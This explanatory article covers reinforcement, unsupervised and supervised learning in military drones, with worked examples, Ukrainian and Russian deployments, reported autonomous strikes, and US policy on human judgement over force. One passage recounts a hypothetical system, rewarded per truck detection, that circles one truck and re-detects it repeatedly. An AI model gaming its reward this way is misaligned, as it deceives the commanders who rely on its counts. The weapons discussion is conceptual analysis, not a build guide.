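# Reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning in military autonomous systems, and what they mean for safety

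## Three ways a machine can learn, and what each does in a weapon

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns its behaviour from data or practice, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. Textbooks usually divide machine learning into three kinds. In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answer and the program learns to reproduce the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program finds groups, regularities or outliers in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning (RL, which some military writers call "reinforced learning"), the program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time.

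Most of the machine learning in today's weapons is supervised, but armed forces and their suppliers are now testing reinforcement and unsupervised learning. The effect on safety depends largely on what people have to specify before training and what they can check afterward, and the three kinds of learning differ a lot in both.

A small drone with a camera can illustrate all three kinds of learning. Its job is to find an army truck somewhere in a few square kilometres of countryside and fly to it. The drone may only film the truck, or it may carry an explosive charge. The learning problem is nearly the same either way, so civilian drone research is directly relevant to weapons.

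### Learning is one thing, autonomy another

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, though people often confuse them. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, where "select" covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors and software determine what it hits, and the person does not know beforehand exactly what, where or when.

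The ICRC's definition doesn't require a weapon to learn. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, though they learn nothing. A drone packed with neural networks falls outside the ICRC's definition if a person picks every target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its arsenal. An advantage of the ICRC's definition is that it depends on something observable, whether a person does anything between activation and attack.

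Suppose the camera drone is armed. With a human in the loop, it finds the truck, sends back a picture and circles until an operator approves the strike. With a human on the loop, it sends the same picture and strikes after, say, ten seconds unless the operator stops it. Whitty (2022), in *The Battle with Data*, an introduction to machine learning by a US Marine Corps officer, explains that the on-the-loop system goes ahead if the person does nothing. So a drone with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, though a supervised one. ICRC adds that supervision only helps if the operator knows what is going on, has enough time to step in, and has a working means of doing so, such as a radio link. If an enemy jams the link during those ten seconds, the operator can't stop the strike.

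### Supervised learning

The drone first needs to recognise a truck. Its developers collect many thousands of aerial photographs, and people mark the ones that contain an army truck. The recogniser is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a photograph and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "certainly a truck".

Hastie, Friedman and Tibshirani (2001), in *Unsupervised Learning*, a chapter of their statistics textbook, describe this as "learning with a teacher". The student gives an answer ŷ for each example x, and the teacher supplies the correct answer y, or the size of the error, or both. A loss function turns the gap into a number. Their example is the squared error:

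L(y, ŷ) = (y − ŷ)²

If the photograph does show a truck, the label y is 1. An output of 0.7 then costs 0.09, and an output of 0.2 costs 0.64. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N labelled photographs as small as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

In practice the training program works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average, shifts every parameter slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats this a great many times. (Image recognisers mostly use a different loss from the squared error, but the procedure is the same.)

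A recogniser with enough parameters can achieve a low average loss on its training photographs by in effect memorising them, and then fail on new ones. Engineers call this overfitting, and Whitty warns that too many similar examples can cause it. To check for it, developers hold back some labelled photographs, called the test set, and measure the loss on those.

In a weapon, supervised learning mainly provides recognition. It can also teach a drone to fly if developers record a human pilot and treat each stick movement as the correct response to what the camera showed at that moment. But a skilled pilot rarely gets into a bad position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one, and the drone's small errors will eventually put it in a position the pilot was never in.

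### Unsupervised learning

Suppose the developers have a hundred hours of drone footage and nobody to label it. They can still sort the data into groups, and a common method for this is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The method starts with k centres, often placed at random. It assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

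A small case shows the whole procedure. Six vehicles, measured from the air, are 4, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 12 metres long, and the user asks for two groups. Let the centres start, rather badly, at 4 and 5. Only the 4-metre vehicle is nearest to the first centre, so the other five go to the second, whose average is 8.8. With centres at 4 and 8.8, the 5- and 6-metre vehicles now lie closer to the first. The averages become 5 and 11, the next round moves nothing, and the method stops with three short vehicles and three long ones. Each step lowers, or at least never raises, the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups:

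minimise Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum runs over the points x in group j, and μⱼ is the average of that group. In the example the sum ends at 4. A real application would describe each vehicle with hundreds of numbers taken from its image, but the arithmetic would be the same.

The two groups have no names. The method sorted only by length, so the long vehicles could be army trucks, coaches, or a mix of both. In Whitty's military example of the same contrast, a supervised system might identify a particular type of aircraft, while an unsupervised one may only put all the vehicles in one group and all the aircraft in another. That can still be useful for sorting new data, or for detecting a change in a scene and pointing another sensor at it.

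Grouping is the older face of unsupervised learning. The form that now matters most is self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts hidden parts of its own data, and most large models, including the language models behind chatbots, start out this way. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, showed how to do it with pictures. They cut each image into a grid of patches and hid 75% of them at random. One network, the encoder, processed only the visible quarter. A second and smaller network, the decoder, took the encoder's output and filled in the missing pixels. The score was again a squared error, averaged over the hidden patches only:

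minimise the average of (true pixel − predicted pixel)² over hidden patches

Nobody has to label the images, because the hidden pixels serve as the correct answers. If only a few patches are missing, a network can fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. Three quarters of the image is deliberately hidden so that the network does better by learning how the parts of whole objects fit together, for instance that a cab and two wheels usually belong to a longer body.

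Filling in missing pixels is useful because it trains the encoder. After this stage, Kaiming He and colleagues discarded the decoder and trained the encoder further on labelled photographs, in the ordinary supervised way. On ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about a million everyday photographs, one of their large networks reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 82.5% when they trained it from labels alone. The labelled stage took 50 passes through the data, compared with 200 for training from scratch, though the unlabelled stage had taken 800. This makes the method attractive to a military developer with plenty of footage and few labels.

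### Reinforcement learning

Once the drone has recognised the truck, a person or a program still has to steer it there by turning what the camera shows into motor commands many times a second, in wind, while the truck may be driving off. Nobody could write down the right command for every situation. Reinforcement learning needs only a judgement afterwards of whether a flight went well, which is fairly easy to make.

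In reinforcement learning, the state is the actual situation, including the wind and the positions and speeds of the drone and the truck. The drone gets only an observation of the state from its sensors, and the two can differ badly, since a truck hidden behind trees looks the same as no truck. An action is a command to the motors. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. The reward is a number that scores each step, and these scores define the goal.

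Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026), in *Learning to Fly*, trained a simulated quadcopter very close to the example, which has to keep a target centred in its camera at a set distance. Their policy takes in twelve numbers. Nine describe the drone's motion and tilt, and the other three give the target's horizontal and vertical offset in the picture and its relative distance. The policy outputs four numbers, which set total thrust and the turning forces in roll, pitch and yaw. At every time step, the reward adds points for keeping the target centred, at the right distance and in view, and subtracts points for spinning and for straying from the proper height. People chose how much weight each of these five terms gets.

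Training aims at the reward over a whole flight, with later rewards counting for less:

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far ahead the consequences of an action count. "Expected" means averaged over all the flights the policy might produce, since wind, sensor noise and starting positions vary. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the effect of discounting. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the policy has a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. With γ at 0.95 and ten steps a second, the policy in effect plans about two seconds ahead, and a crash ten seconds away carries less than one per cent of its full weight.

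A round of training consists of trial flights, a score for each flight and an update. Suppose the simulated drone starts with the truck at the left edge of its picture. The policy assigns a probability to each available action and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated flights from the same start can differ. In flight A, the drone turns left, keeps the truck in view and reaches it on the third step, for rewards of 0, 0 and 1. In flight B, it pitches forward too hard and loses the truck, for rewards of 0, −1 and 0. With γ at 0.9, flight A scores 0.81 and flight B scores −0.9, so the average is just below zero. The update then changes the policy's parameters to make flight A's actions more likely in the situations where they occurred and flight B's less likely, in proportion to how far each flight's score was from the average.

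This method is crude because the update encourages every move in Flight A, including any clumsy ones. Over many thousands of flights, a clumsy move also appears in poor flights, so its effect mostly cancels out. Jamwal and Chebrolu used a popular refinement, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can shift the policy.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two important ways. First, the score measures how good an action turned out to be but doesn't identify the right action, so the policy has to find good behaviour by trial and error, including behaviour no designer thought of. Second, the policy's own actions determine what data it gets next, so a drone that never flies low collects no data on what happens there. Developers control the reward and the training environment, but the search determines how the policy gets the reward. The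 ICRC compares this to a drop of water landing on an unfamiliar mountain. Anyone can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which route it will take.

### One drone, several kinds of learning

Real designs combine the three methods. For the camera drone, it would be sensible to start by training a general-purpose encoder on the hundred hours of unlabelled footage, using masked-patch training. A few thousand labelled photographs would then be used to train the encoder to recognise trucks, and RL in a simulator would produce the policy that flies the drone.

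Researchers already combine supervised and reinforcement learning. *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025) describes a simulated drone that chases another drone over an African savannah. YOLOv11, an off-the-shelf detector trained by supervised learning, draws a box around the target in each camera frame, and a reinforcement learning policy trained with PPO steers the chaser. Jamwal and Chebrolu simplified the recognition step to a colour filter, and they point out that any detector would work if it output the same few numbers.

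When recognition and flight are separate, the flight policy receives only an offset and a distance, not a picture. If the recogniser puts its box around a coach instead of a truck, the policy will fly to the coach just as skilfully, and better flying makes the mistake worse. Reinforcement learning has no part in choosing the target here. It would if the developers trained a single policy to turn camera pixels into motor commands, or let a policy decide which of several vehicles to pursue. Saying that a weapon "uses reinforcement learning" is therefore not very informative without saying which decisions the policy makes.

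### Simulation, frozen policies and continued learning

Almost all of this practice takes place in simulation, where a beginner policy's constant crashes do no damage and many copies of the drone can run side by side. The simulator can also supply an enemy. In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

When training ends, the developers can fix the parameters permanently, which produces a frozen policy. A frozen policy still reacts to what it observes. If the truck swerves, the observation changes and so does the command. But the rule linking the two stays the same, so the same observation always gives the same command (or the same odds of each command, if the policy keeps its random element). Jamwal and Chebrolu froze their policies before testing them, and only then added noise to the commands and the camera cues, or blanked out the target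 in about one time step in five. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports policies that went straight from simulation to a real quadcopter in an indoor arena without further tuning, so they were frozen too.

The alternative is continued learning, in which the system keeps training after it enters service, during missions or between them. The camera drone might adjust its parameters in flight as it learns how a damaged rotor behaves, or overnight using the day's recordings. ICRC notes that most civilian applications stop training before deployment because combining training with use leads to more errors. It cites a chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon expressed extremist views. After an update, the drone is also no longer running the model that was tested. Whitty accepts that military systems will need retraining as adversaries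 change their equipment, and wants them revalidated when that happens, much as pilots have to requalify.

A frozen system is vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained in and those it meets in use. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of software that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of images but fails when the weather changes. Distribution shift can affect all three kinds of learning. A truck recogniser trained on summer photographs may fail in snow, groupings learned in one province may put the wrong vehicles together in the next, and a policy trained in light wind may fail in a gale. In war, an enemy can also cause the shift on purpose. Whitty suggests that painting an aircraft a new shade could be enough to make an enemy's trained software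 less effective.

Distribution shift can also arise when every image looks familiar but the mix of vehicles changes. For example, a recogniser might correctly classify 95% of army trucks and 95% of other vehicles on a test set that is half trucks. If it is then flown over a valley with ten army trucks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it will flag nine or ten of the trucks and about fifty of the civilian vehicles. Roughly five alarms in six will be false, even though the recogniser still classifies each type of vehicle as accurately as it did in the laboratory.

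### What the tester has to go on

Verification means showing that a finished system meets its written requirements, while validation means showing that those requirements suit the real task. A drone required to recognise 95% of trucks in daylight photographs may pass verification but fail validation if the army plans to fly it at dusk.

A tester can measure the supervised part's accuracy on labelled photographs held back from training. If the recogniser gets 950 out of 1,000 right, its accuracy on photographs from the same source is 95%, give or take about one and a half percentage points. Two laboratories can repeat the test and compare results. The figure applies to the battlefield only as far as the photographs resemble it, and the ICRC observes that nobody can train or test a system on every input it might encounter.

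With unsupervised learning, the tester has no right answers to compare with. K-means reports the sum of squared distances, but that number cannot show whether the groups are the ones anybody needed. Splitting those six vehicles into three groups lowers the best sum from 4 to 2.5. Splitting them into six lowers it to zero, which is a perfect score, but the result is useless because every vehicle is in a group of its own. Masked-patch training also has an exact error, but it measures how well the model restores pixels. He and colleagues judged their encoder by adding labels and measuring recognition, which is a supervised test that a developer without labels cannot run.

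A tester can easily run a policy trained by RL through ten thousand simulated missions and add up the reward. A high total shows that the policy is good at the job only to the extent that the reward measures the job well. One sound precaution is to measure success separately. Jamwal and Chebrolu counted a time step as successful only when the target was in view and the errors in centring and distance were both below fixed limits, which a tester can check without relying on the reward.

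Puscas describes a hypothetical case in which developers reward a system for each military truck it detects in an area. The system finds one truck, circles over it, and detects it again and again. This behavior earns a high reward, and if the written requirement asks only for as many detections as possible, the system also passes verification. The requirement is at fault, and a tester will discover this only by asking why the commander wanted the count.

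## The case for moving beyond labelled data

Supervised learning gives testers something to measure, but people have to label the examples first, and in a war the examples go out of date. The officers, developers and analysts who see reinforcement and unsupervised learning as the next step start from that problem. They also point out that jamming cuts drones off from their pilots and that some fights are too fast for people. They add that human examples can't teach a tactic no human has tried, and that one person can't steer a large swarm. Ukraine is the best place to check these arguments, because both armies have spent years putting machine learning on drones under these pressures.

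### Labels go out of date

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Ukraine's labelling team ran into the problem. In 2022, volunteers who later became the Avengers team in the defence ministry collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled it, and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles. Then the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along the highways. This distribution shift made the roadside footage, and the models trained on it, much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles at new sizes, angles and resolutions and needed new labels.

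The ministry didn't have enough staff for the labelling, so volunteers and private companies helped. The Avengers team wrote common labelling rules and built a separate test set, which shows the same tank in different colours, camouflaged, hidden in a bush and under an anti-drone net. In 2026 the ministry opened Avengers Labs, a platform where approved arms companies can train their own models on this material. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes it as a labelled library of what Russian forces look like from a drone. According to Mukhina's (2026) *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, up to 12 British companies may use it too, provided the data never leaves the protected system.

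Five million frames is only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that the archive Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026 holds more than two million hours and grows by over five terabytes a day. The comparison is a little unfair, since a good training set leaves out frames that look almost the same. Still, nobody is going to label two million hours of video. A self-supervised model could learn from all of it and would need labels only for the last stage of training.

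Labelling also takes time. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates every station remotely. During that week, the stations may miss the new weapon or mistake it for something else. An unsupervised method that looks for outliers could flag the unfamiliar engine sound on the first night. It couldn't identify the weapon, but it would alert the team to start collecting recordings.

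Russia has also used the repainting trick that Whitty suggested. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

### Jamming, speed and the shortage of pilots

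Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Operators told CSIS that only 10 to 15% of missions with the cheap models succeed, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. Jamming cuts the radio link, hills and buildings block it, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h covers 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at where the vehicle was.

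The usual remedy is last-mile navigation, in which the pilot finds the target and flips a switch, and the drone's own computer flies the rest of the way. Russia protects valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from farther out can fly through the jamming without a pilot. CSIS puts the success rate with this kind of guidance at 70 to 80%. At a success rate of 12%, an army uses about eight drones per hit, compared with between one and two at 75%. CSIS's interviewees gave nearly the same numbers.

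These percentages are estimates from interviews, some with companies in the industry, not results from a controlled trial. "Success" is also defined fairly loosely, since the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily a weak spot on it. The gain depends on the pilot's skill, with a novice becoming several times more effective and a very good pilot perhaps twice as effective. That still matters a great deal to an army short of good pilots, especially as soldiers can learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

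Speed matters most in defence against drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, wants to place sentry drones in front of a trench, where they would watch the sky, take off by themselves and ram incoming FPV drones. Larger interceptors are more developed. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95% of an interception and has worked in combat against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. It is unclear whether the remaining 5% includes the decision to strike.

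The shortage of people is another reason to pursue autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still steered the machines by remote control. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let a single operator control strikes on several targets at once. It would also let operators work from farther away, which would help protect them from Russia's Rubicon drone unit, which prioritizes killing them.

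### Tactics nobody has demonstrated

A drone that learns from recordings of pilots will, at best, fly roughly as well as those pilots. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. In the board game Go, programs trained by self-play found strong moves that human experts had long dismissed, and supporters hope drones and AI-flown fighters will likewise find effective tactics that pilots have dismissed.

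The argument is even stronger for swarms. Nobody has ever flown fifty drones at once by hand, so there are no recordings to copy and no right answers to use as labels. In a simulator, fifty copies of a policy can be trained together and rewarded for the group's result, so that the policy learns how to divide the work. This is the best argument for reinforcement learning in particular, though the evidence comes from games and simulations, not from the war in Ukraine.

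In the CSIS study, Bondar makes the related claim that some Ukrainian target-recognition systems use reinforcement learning, and that with it and other adaptive techniques a drone can learn new enemy tactics and keep improving its aim. Suppose Russian drivers start braking hard whenever they hear a drone. A drone that aims ahead of the truck will now overshoot and receive no reward, and after enough misses the update will favour aiming later. Its advantage over a recogniser is that nobody has to notice or label the trick for it to adapt.

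But the policy can learn from a miss only if data about the miss gets back to the developers. An attack drone usually destroys itself, and where jamming is bad enough to justify autonomy, it may also block the video that would show what happened. Developers could train the policy against braking trucks in a simulator, but someone would first have to notice the braking and program it in, which is much the same work as labelling. Bondar's claim is better read as a forecast. She names no product that learns this way, none of her eleven case studies mentions reinforcement learning, and she writes that the AI in use on the battlefield is limited, for now, to basic recognition and tracking.

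### What the two armies have fielded

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-enhanced autonomy, out of nearly two million drones that year. That is one in 200.

Most of the designs in CSIS's study combine a supervised recogniser with ordinary flight software. The ZIR module uses a pretrained model to identify infantry, tanks, trucks, civilian cars and other objects, and locks on from a kilometre away. To navigate, it uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot with hand-written rules. The Fourth Law's module, which costs $50 to $100, uses one program to track the target and another to fly, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI, used factor graph optimisation to help a reconnaissance aircraft work out its position under jamming. This method combines readings from several sensors statistically and doesn't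 involve learning a policy by trial and reward.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that neither side had used such drones at scale. It reports worse performance than CSIS does. After almost two years of testing, a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat. The gap is large, though the two figures may be for different cameras. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locks onto an armoured vehicle and then swerves into a pile of debris.

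Meanwhile, both armies dealt with jamming more simply by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. The cable is heavy, leaves less room for explosives and limits flight time, but it needs no machine learning.

Simple machine vision has since become common, at least on the Russian side. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood attack drone that originally cost about $300, now has some form of it. Russia launched roughly 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, against about 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. The operator picks the target, and the software follows whatever part of the picture stands out and moves, but it can't tell a truck from a bus. Engineers can write such a tracker with little or no machine learning, so the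 most widely used "AI drone" in the war relies little on any of the three kinds of learning.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that by August 2026 the two armies were still using machine vision at scale only for the final approach, after an operator had chosen the target. Both were only testing drones that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Crimea. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person.

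In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator. She also reports that analysts suspect Russia's recent daytime raids are partly meant to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

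### Attacks without an operator

The earliest reported attack of this kind was Ukrainian and became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), about two years earlier ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who thinks Ukraine should change its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack. Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

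Neither article explains how the developers trained those drones, and a drone that attacks everything in an area doesn't need to be good at telling targets apart. If the story is true, it matters a lot for law and policy, but it is poor evidence of progress in machine learning.

Ukrainian specialists took apart the wreckage of several Russian V2Us, small attack drones that carry up to three kilograms of explosive. Those from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other outside link, so no operator could have steered them. An onboard Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, reportedly runs YOLOv5, an older relative of the detector in the savannah chase experiment. Like that detector, YOLOv5 learns from labelled images. CSIS also writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion and not by category, which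 is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, since it assigns a category to every box it draws. If the report about YOLOv5 is right, the most autonomous Russian drone that CSIS describes uses supervised learning to pick its targets.

The V2U's group behaviour is harder to explain. Six or seven V2Us fly in formation, apparently recognising each other by coloured markings on their wings, and they scatter and regroup after losing one. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. This is the closest thing reported from this war to a tactic that no pilot demonstrated. But CSIS says its explanation of the markings is an inference, and programmers have simulated convincing flocks with a few handwritten rules since the 1980s. Nothing in CSIS's account of the V2U suggests that reinforcement learning was involved.

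The best-documented case is a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Kramer (2026) investigated for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators had programmed a Russian drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station it picked its own target, most likely the propane tanks, but it hit a wall and killed three civilians. The Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, so Ukrainian officials could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and code showing what kinds of object it had learned to attack. Most of this information comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two similar drones each carried an Nvidia computer.

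Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". That could mean reinforcement learning, since such policies practise in simulators. It could just as well mean that the developers rendered thousands of artificial pictures of propane tanks and trained an ordinary recogniser on them. Rendering software records where it places each tank, so it can label every picture automatically and with perfect accuracy. The list of target types in the code fits the second reading better, though it doesn't settle the matter.

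### Whether better supervised learning would be enough

Artificial pictures are one way to speed up labelling. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) discusses them together with federated training, in which several organisations improve a shared model without handing over their data. The Avengers team also used models to help its analysts annotate footage, and found that several small models, each for one type of footage, beat a single large one. Small models are also quick to retrain. Zvook's week can therefore support either side of the argument, because a week is very fast for a defence ministry but still a long time to be unable to detect a new missile by its sound.

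The results are decent but not excellent. Euromaidan Press reports that a system trained on Avengers data watches more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets, though a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that good pilots could see. Pretraining on unlabelled video would probably help, but developers would still need labels for the last stage of training and for testing. Part of the problem is also the camera. Detection becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels, and fixing that requires a better camera, which costs more and is destroyed when the drone explodes.

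Jamming and speed are good reasons to put a computer on the drone, but they don't favour any particular way of training it. Homing missiles have hit fast aircraft since the 1950s with a formula called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here V is the speed at which missile and target are closing, ω is how fast the direction to the target is turning, N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5, and a is how hard the missile should accelerate sideways. If the direction isn't turning, the two are on a collision course and no correction is needed. For an interceptor closing at 60 metres per second on a drone whose direction turns by 0.05 radians per second, with N at 4, the required acceleration is 12 metres per second squared, which is slightly more than gravity and within a quadcopter's ability. The formula does worse against a target that detects the interceptor and dodges. Policies trained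 by competition, like those in the indoor interception experiment, could do better against such targets.

The remaining cases are new tactics and swarms, for which supervised learning has no correct answers to learn from. A planning program can partly fill this gap by working out, slowly and on a large computer, which drone should go for which target. A small network can then learn to copy its answers. This should work for dividing up a list of targets, but it is less promising against an enemy who adapts, because the planner needs a model of what the enemy will do. Reinforcement learning with self-play addresses that problem, so it is the natural choice for swarms that have to outwit an opponent.

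The war in Ukraine has so far provided little evidence of how well drone swarms work. Ukraine's swarms were still small experiments when CSIS studied them. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including one in which a large uncrewed aircraft would direct up to ten small ones. CSIS found no confirmed use of such a swarm in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

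## The case for strict limits and the case for prohibition

A learned policy that can surprise the enemy may also act in ways that the officer who launches it did not expect. The US Defense Department, several allied governments and many safety engineers think armies can manage this risk. They would allow learned systems in weapons if developers test them under realistic conditions, each mission has a defined purpose and area, and a commander is accountable for the result. The ICRC, disarmament campaigners and some digital-rights advocates doubt that this is enough. They want to keep a system out of weapons if nobody can predict its effects, and they suspect that this applies to many learning systems. Both sides appeal to the same law and agree on many points.

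### The Pentagon's limits

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The first version, from November 2012, aimed to reduce "unintended engagements", or attacks that nobody meant to make. FAS, an American research group, quotes the causes of failure named in the 2012 text, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, weak communications, coding mistakes and enemy hacking.

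The current version of the directive dates from January 2023. According to a summary by the US Department of Defense, developers must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate them must act with care and obey the law of war, and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. A weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before fielding.

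The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. "Appropriate" can mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person chose the area and the type of target an hour earlier. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. An American company could therefore develop the truck-hunting drone with no operator, provided it passed the tests and reviews. Tan adds that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy, so a change in the rules could make them autonomous without any change to the weapons themselves.

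Safety engineers would call these limits an operating envelope, like the crosswind limit in an aircraft's flight manual. Suppose developers freeze the camera drone's policy and test it in daylight, over open farmland, in winds of up to ten metres per second. The army may then launch it only in those conditions, for twenty minutes, inside an area two kilometres on each side, with a simpler controller ready to turn it back at the edge. The directive doesn't require developers to freeze the policy, but it requires new tests when learning changes the system, so freezing it is easier. The commander needs to predict only what the drone might attack inside the area and how often it will choose the wrong target, not every turn it makes.

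Some of the conditions that matter are hard to measure. Operators can measure wind speed, but no instrument shows whether the vehicles in the valley look enough like the ones in the training photographs. Limits also do little good if people choose them badly. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July flew to the gas station its operators had picked, and apparently aimed for a type of target in its software.

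America's allies use similar language. Since 2022, British policy has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles require that people be able to switch off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, identifies three such formulas among Australia's coalition partners. It also notes that formal doctrine does not yet give units procedures to follow, and offers five draft procedures.

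### A directive under revision

The American limits may be about to loosen. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and sets a 90-day deadline. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops, allies and civilians under a rushed revision, and warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

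The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and says autonomous weapons must respect the chain of command. It makes commanders at every level personally accountable, but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not what a weapon hits. In July, Tan described the revision as still pending. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

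Some senators want to put parts of the 2023 policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. The bill also calls for human judgement but doesn't specify what that would involve.

Suppliers can set limits too. Arms Control Today reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

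### What the law asks of a commander

Three rules of the law of war govern the choice of targets. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, traces them to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as customary law.

Distinction (Articles 48 and 52) means an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. The attacker may lawfully target an army truck, for example, but not a coach full of tourists.

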